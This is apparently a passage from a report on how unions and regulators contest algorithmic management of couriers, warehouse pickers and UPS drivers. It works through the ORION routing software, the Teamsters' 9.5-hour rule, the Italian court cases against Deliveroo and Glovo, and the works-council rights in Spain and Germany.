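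### Fewer or worse offers

A deactivated courier can point to a date, usually a message, and a company that has to answer for the decision, while a courier whose offers gradually get worse may have none of these. Washington's rules for ride-hailing drivers require a loss of access lasting at least three days. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards defines deactivation under the city's ordinance as a block on the ability to work. Australian law also covers workers whose access is "so significantly altered" that they can in effect no longer work, but not a worker who gets half as many orders as before.

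Such a decline can cost a courier as much as losing the account, but it leaves no clear event to appeal. A courier who earns €500 a week and loses 40 per cent of that to worse offers is €10,400 worse off after a year. A courier on the same pay who is locked out for 20 weeks and returns without back pay loses €10,000.

The first courier could ask for an explanation under the Platform Work Directive where national law provides for it, but would first have to notice the pattern and tell it apart from a quiet season. Lawmakers could give couriers something to appeal by requiring platforms to notify anyone who receives far fewer offers than similar couriers nearby for a month. The notice would have to state whether past refusals, ratings or complaints had contributed, and the courier could then ask for a review of those records.

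## Contesting the system collectively

An owner-operator who gets fewer loads after refusing an unsafe trip can't see what other drivers were offered, but a union could collect those figures. Suppose offers to ten drivers who refused unsafe loads fell 40 per cent, from 200 in the month before to 120 in the month after. Offers to thirty similar drivers who refused nothing fell 10 per cent, from 600 to 540. The market then explains about a quarter of the first group's loss, and the union can ask the broker about the rest. The European Trade Union Confederation invited unions across Europe to pool Uber drivers' records for a similar purpose (*Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm*, 2025).

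A group can also challenge parts of a system that individual appeals do not change. A picker can get a false entry corrected, but the warehouse will not lower its threshold for one person. Courier A, in the earlier dispatch example, had no error to correct, but a union could ask the platform to change the program's objective, for example to penalize very long days as well as total travel time.

### Route software at UPS

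UPS plans its drivers' routes with a program called ORION. According to *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (2017), ORION produced a daily route for each of the company's 55,000 US drivers, based on that day's packages, while keeping routes reasonably consistent from day to day. When UPS introduced the program, drivers complained that their routes were inconsistent. *Meet ORION* (2014), from Teamsters for a Democratic Union, a reform group within the drivers' union, warned that drivers might never run a route the same way twice.

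The International Brotherhood of Teamsters represents about 340,000 UPS workers. Its current contract, the *National Master United Parcel Service Agreement* (2023), runs until July 2028. UPS must give the union written details of any significant new technology at least 45 days before a joint meeting, and it must normally hold that meeting before introducing the technology. Disputes the two sides can't settle go through the grievance procedure and possibly to arbitration.

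This gives the union time to object, but it may not cover a change in ORION's settings. The contract defines technological change as a change in "equipment or materials" that affects jobs or working conditions. If UPS set ORION to prioritize saving miles over shortening the working day, drivers' hours could change without any new equipment, and the company could argue that it owed the union no notice.

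### Tracking data and discipline

The contract limits how UPS can use data from its vehicles and handheld devices. UPS may not discipline an employee based solely on location tracking or vehicle sensors, unless the employee intended to defraud the company. Forgetting what the device recorded does not count as dishonesty. For other offences serious enough for dismissal, a manager must confirm the violation by direct observation or other evidence. The contract also bars recording inside the cab.

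Union president Sean O'Brien described the protection more broadly, saying that UPS can't use data from any type of technology to discipline drivers (Solomon, *UPS must negotiate with Teamsters before introducing new technologies*). The contract doesn't go that far, because a manager can use tracking data to decide whom to watch and then discipline a driver for what the manager sees. Another clause seems to allow a warning based on the data alone if the driver has already been verbally counselled for the identical infraction.

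Drivers can also use the data themselves. They and the union may inspect the working time recorded on the handheld device, and UPS may not reduce paid time in those records without the driver's knowledge. By January 2026, the contract required a payroll system that shows start and finish times and any changes a manager makes. Drivers with these records can prove that they worked a long day without knowing how ORION planned it.

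### The 9.5 rule

Each January, UPS drivers can join a list for protection from long workdays. Except during the peak season from mid-November to mid-January, UPS must make a reasonable effort to keep listed drivers' days below 9.5 hours. If a listed driver works longer than that on three days in one week, the driver can file a grievance and may receive triple pay for the time over 9.5 hours.

After more than four paid penalties in a calendar year, managers and union officials must meet to decide how to fix the problem. If it continues, the penalty can rise to quadruple pay. A joint committee, with two members from each side, can order UPS to change the driver's schedule. The union can also demand a review of staffing at a depot with many unresolved grievances and take that dispute to arbitration.

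The penalty can make a shorter day cheaper for UPS. Suppose ORION gives one driver 10.5 hours of work on each of three days and a neighbouring driver 8.5. Moving an hour of work from the first driver to the second each day would give both 9.5 hours but add six miles of driving. At $2 a mile, the uneven plan saves $36 over the three days before any penalty. Overtime pay doesn't change this, because the two drivers work a combined three hours of overtime a day under either plan.

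If the first driver earns $45 an hour, the three hours over 9.5 cost $202.50 at time and a half and $405 at triple time. The penalty adds $202.50, far more than the $36 saved. But UPS pays it only if the driver has signed up, files a grievance and wins. If fewer than about 18 per cent of such weeks end in full payment, the uneven plan is still cheaper.

The rule counts long days rather than total hours. A 44.8-hour week with three 9.6-hour days and two 8-hour days breaks it, but a 53-hour week with two 13-hour days and three 9-hour days does not.

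Under a separate rule, drivers may ask for an eight-hour day up to twice a month, except in November and December, and UPS must adjust the planned work before they start. According to TDU's *UPS Contract Enforcement*, the penalty for breaking this rule is two hours at double pay.

### How drivers have used it

The Teamsters (2025) say UPS paid "tens of millions of dollars" in penalty wages for long days in the first half of 2025. FreightWaves' *UPS settles Teamster grievances, averts strikes in multiple states* attributes the figure to the union and includes UPS's reply that it was keeping to the 2023 agreements. If each breach cost UPS the $405 in the example, $20 million would cover about 49,000 breaches. That would mean the penalty was used often, but also that UPS often broke the rule.

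There is no published national count of sign-ups, grievances or schedule changes, so it is impossible to tell whether drivers' days have become shorter or UPS has simply paid more for long ones. In June 2025 the Teamsters asked UPS for details of all open and settled overtime grievances (Teamsters, 2025).

Enforcement has often been weak. TDU's *Dimes on the Dollar For 9.5 Violations* (2009) describes Oklahoma drivers who waited a year for a ruling. A panel then threw out each driver's first grievance and settled the rest at 40 cents on the dollar. At that rate, UPS would have to pay for about 44 per cent of the long weeks in the example before the penalty outweighed the savings. Later that year, a national panel heard 65 cases and ruled for drivers in 17, according to TDU's *International Strikes Out on Excessive Overtime Grievances* (2009). Sixteen of those came from one Oakland branch,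 where UPS had been paying settlements without reducing the drivers' loads, and the panel ordered it to comply.

The wording has also caused trouble. TDU's *Arbitrator Waters Down 9.5 Rights at UPS* reports that a St. Louis driver lost a claim under an earlier contract, which referred to drivers whom UPS "continually" overworked, because UPS had broken the limit in only one week. TDU's *Sign up for the 9.5 List* now tells drivers to file after a single week with three long days and says that UPS must pay, but the 2023 contract leaves the penalty to the discretion of the officials who decide the case.

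Many drivers at a UPS depot in Charleston, South Carolina, used the rule, which helped them win new full-time jobs. *How We Made UPS Create Full-Time Jobs in Our Local*, written by two union representatives for Labor Notes, describes how the number of full-time drivers fell from 91 to 75. Management said staffing was adequate and rejected the first grievances for lack of proof. For a year, workers recorded every time UPS used lower-paid staff for full-time drivers' work. After buyouts left the remaining drivers with bigger loads, more of them joined the 9.5 list, and UPS began paying thousands of dollars in penalties every couple of weeks. The company first offered three new full-time jobs, then agreed to 12 at the depot and 21 across the union branch.

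The penalties were only part of the pressure, since the workers also had a strong case about the misuse of temporary drivers. The two representatives were describing their own success, so their account does not show how often similar campaigns fail. Still, the drivers won more staff without seeing how ORION worked. A year of records from a whole depot was much harder to dismiss than one driver's long day, which could have had many causes.

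### Timing the work independently

US unions had a way to test production standards long before warehouses used scanners. Under federal labour law, an employer must give a union the information it needs to bargain and to handle grievances. A federal appeals court extended this duty in *Fafnir Bearing Co. v. NLRB* (1966), where a union disputed piece rates that a Connecticut bearings manufacturer had based on time studies. The company shared its studies but would not let the union's expert into the factory to make new ones. The court upheld an order to admit the expert because the union needed independent studies to decide which grievances to take to arbitration.

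A time study involves judgement as well as a stopwatch. The observer times a worker, rates the worker's pace against a normal one, and adds an allowance for rest and interruptions:

$$\text{standard time} = \text{observed time} \times \text{pace rating} \times (1 + \text{allowance})$$

Suppose a picker takes 15 seconds per item and the allowance is 15 per cent. If the observer considers that pace normal, the standard time is 17.25 seconds, or about 209 items an hour. If the observer thinks the picker is working 10 per cent faster than normal, the standard time is almost 19 seconds, or about 190 items an hour. The company's stopwatch readings would not show which quota is fair, but a second observer could challenge the pace rating.

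The same approach could test a rate that software calculates from scans. A picker can get the speed data under state quota laws, but an observer in the aisles could also record blocked shelves, heavy boxes and time spent recovering. The union could then argue that the rate is too fast, even if the software has applied it correctly.

Fafnir does not give unions an automatic right to enter warehouses. In a 1985 case about Holyoke Water Power, the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces federal labour law, said it would weigh a union's need for access against the employer's property rights. An employer could argue that complete scan records make a visit unnecessary. No leading case appears to apply Fafnir to software-generated rates, so unions would have to argue by analogy.

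### What Italian unions won in court

In the Bologna case against Deliveroo, three unions from the CGIL confederation challenged the ranking that decided when riders could book shifts. Deliveroo did not show the court in detail how its program calculated the scores. The unions instead relied on the booking rules and riders' experience. A rider who cancelled less than 24 hours before a shift could lose points, so one who joined a strike at short notice could get worse shifts later.

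That was enough for the unions to win, because once they had shown facts pointing to discrimination, Deliveroo had to disprove it. The court noted that the company could make exceptions for some absences, such as those caused by a fault in the app, but had not done so for strikes or illness. In December 2020 the court ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000 and publish the decision.

Deliveroo had already replaced the booking system with open log-in the month before the ruling, so a low score no longer kept riders from working on a Friday night. The ruling therefore didn't force the change, although the lawsuit may have encouraged it. The €50,000 also didn't repay riders for the shifts they had lost.

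A 2022 Italian law required employers to tell workers and their unions about automated systems that affected them, including the systems' logic, main parameters and measures for correcting errors. In April 2023, a court in Palermo found that Glovo's subsidiary Foodinho had acted against the unions by refusing to provide this information, and ordered the company to disclose it. The same court ruled against Uber Eats that June.

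In November 2023, the Palermo court found that Foodinho's Excellence Score discriminated indirectly because it favoured riders who could work often at the busiest times, which riders with children or a disability might be less able to do. Glovo has since dropped shift booking in Italy as well. The information order and the discrimination ruling were more useful together than either would have been alone. Listing a score's parameters doesn't change the score, but a court can examine it better if the company has to explain it.

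The Italian government narrowed the duty in May 2023. The duty now covers only fully automated systems, so it may not apply where a dispatcher approves each load. It also exempts systems protected by trade secrets.

### Works councils in Spain and Germany

Since 2021, Spanish employers have had to tell works councils, which employees elect to represent them within a company, about the "parameters, rules and instructions" behind algorithms that affect working conditions. This duty came with the law that made delivery riders employees, but it applies to every kind of employer. A truck driver's representatives could use it to ask whether refusing loads affects later offers. The duty does not require the company to negotiate over the answer, and individual workers cannot use it to demand reasons for a particular decision.

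Just Eat's agreement with Spain's two largest unions, also from 2021, adds a joint committee on the company's algorithm. The company must inform workers' representatives about the data and rules that affect working conditions. Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates platforms, reports that Just Eat and the unions renewed the agreement in 2025 and that about a hundred representatives now work on riders' behalf. Fairwork gave Just Eat 7 points out of 10, the highest score among the seven platforms it rated.

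Public accounts of what the committee has seen, or of any setting it has changed, are hard to find. Fairwork still lists poor algorithmic transparency among the delivery sector's problems. Just Eat's high score also reflects its safety equipment, sick pay and hourly wages. Hourly wages make the dispatch program less important to riders, because losing one order does not directly reduce their pay.

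Glovo finished moving its Spanish riders to employment contracts in July 2025, and riders in Pamplona elected the company's first works council. But Fairwork found that Glovo also uses subcontracted fleets. A works council at one of these smaller subcontractors can ask about the subcontractor's own systems, but the subcontractor may not know how Glovo's program assigns orders.

German works councils have a stronger right, because an employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces or uses technology capable of monitoring employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. A warehouse council could insist that the employer use team averages instead of individual rates, or delete scans after a week. Councils also have a say over when shifts begin and end, which covers part of what scheduling software does. The monitoring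 right does not by itself let a council choose what a dispatch program minimises.

Companies seldom publish these agreements, so it is hard to count how many have changed a rate or roster. Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady's *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* (2023) found that worker representatives at call centres in Germany and Norway had used such rights together with data protection law to limit monitoring. Software measures each worker's output in call centres, as it does in warehouses, but the study did not test whether the limits reduced injuries or fatigue.

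### Secrecy, skills and membership

To bargain over a booking score, a union needs the factors, weights and thresholds, and ideally the chance to see how a different weight would change the results. It rarely needs the source code. Employers often object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. Competitors could learn something from exact weights, so an independent expert could examine them under a duty of confidentiality. In *Detroit Edison Co. v. NLRB* (1979), the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer did not have to give an employee aptitude test directly to the union. The employer had offered to show it to a psychologist of the union's choice.

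Most unions also lack people who can analyse thousands of shifts. In a manual for unions, ETUC recommends that they build their own data teams, sharing the cost with other unions if necessary, and bring in specialists. It also supports giving shop stewards a place on a company body that oversees workers' data. In Germany, the employer normally pays for a works council's expert, and since 2021 a council assessing AI has not had to prove that it needs one. It still has to agree with the employer on who the expert is and what they cost. The Platform Work Directive gives some platform workers' representatives a similar right.

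The outside audits of Foodinho's app and Uber's pay are fairly good evidence that experts can find problems. There is much less evidence that hiring an expert leads to shorter days, safer work rates or better pay. The 2009 schedule orders from UPS's joint committee are more concrete than anything public from Just Eat's joint algorithm committee, perhaps because the UPS committee had a specific limit to enforce.

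Low union membership is a harder problem. Only about 6 per cent of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union, and the right to information in Fafnir depends on having one. Self-employed couriers generally fall outside that law. Even a recognised union is not always enough. ETUC points out that Uber introduced dynamic pricing in Britain despite its agreement with the GMB union. Recognition gave drivers a representative but no veto over how the software set their pay.

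Companies can also replace a system after a union has spent years learning how it works, as Deliveroo did with its shift ranking. A right to information before each change helps, but the union still has to learn the new system from scratch. A limit on the system's results, such as the hours people work, is harder to avoid. If UPS replaced ORION, a listed driver who worked more than 9.5 hours on three days in a week could still file the same grievance.
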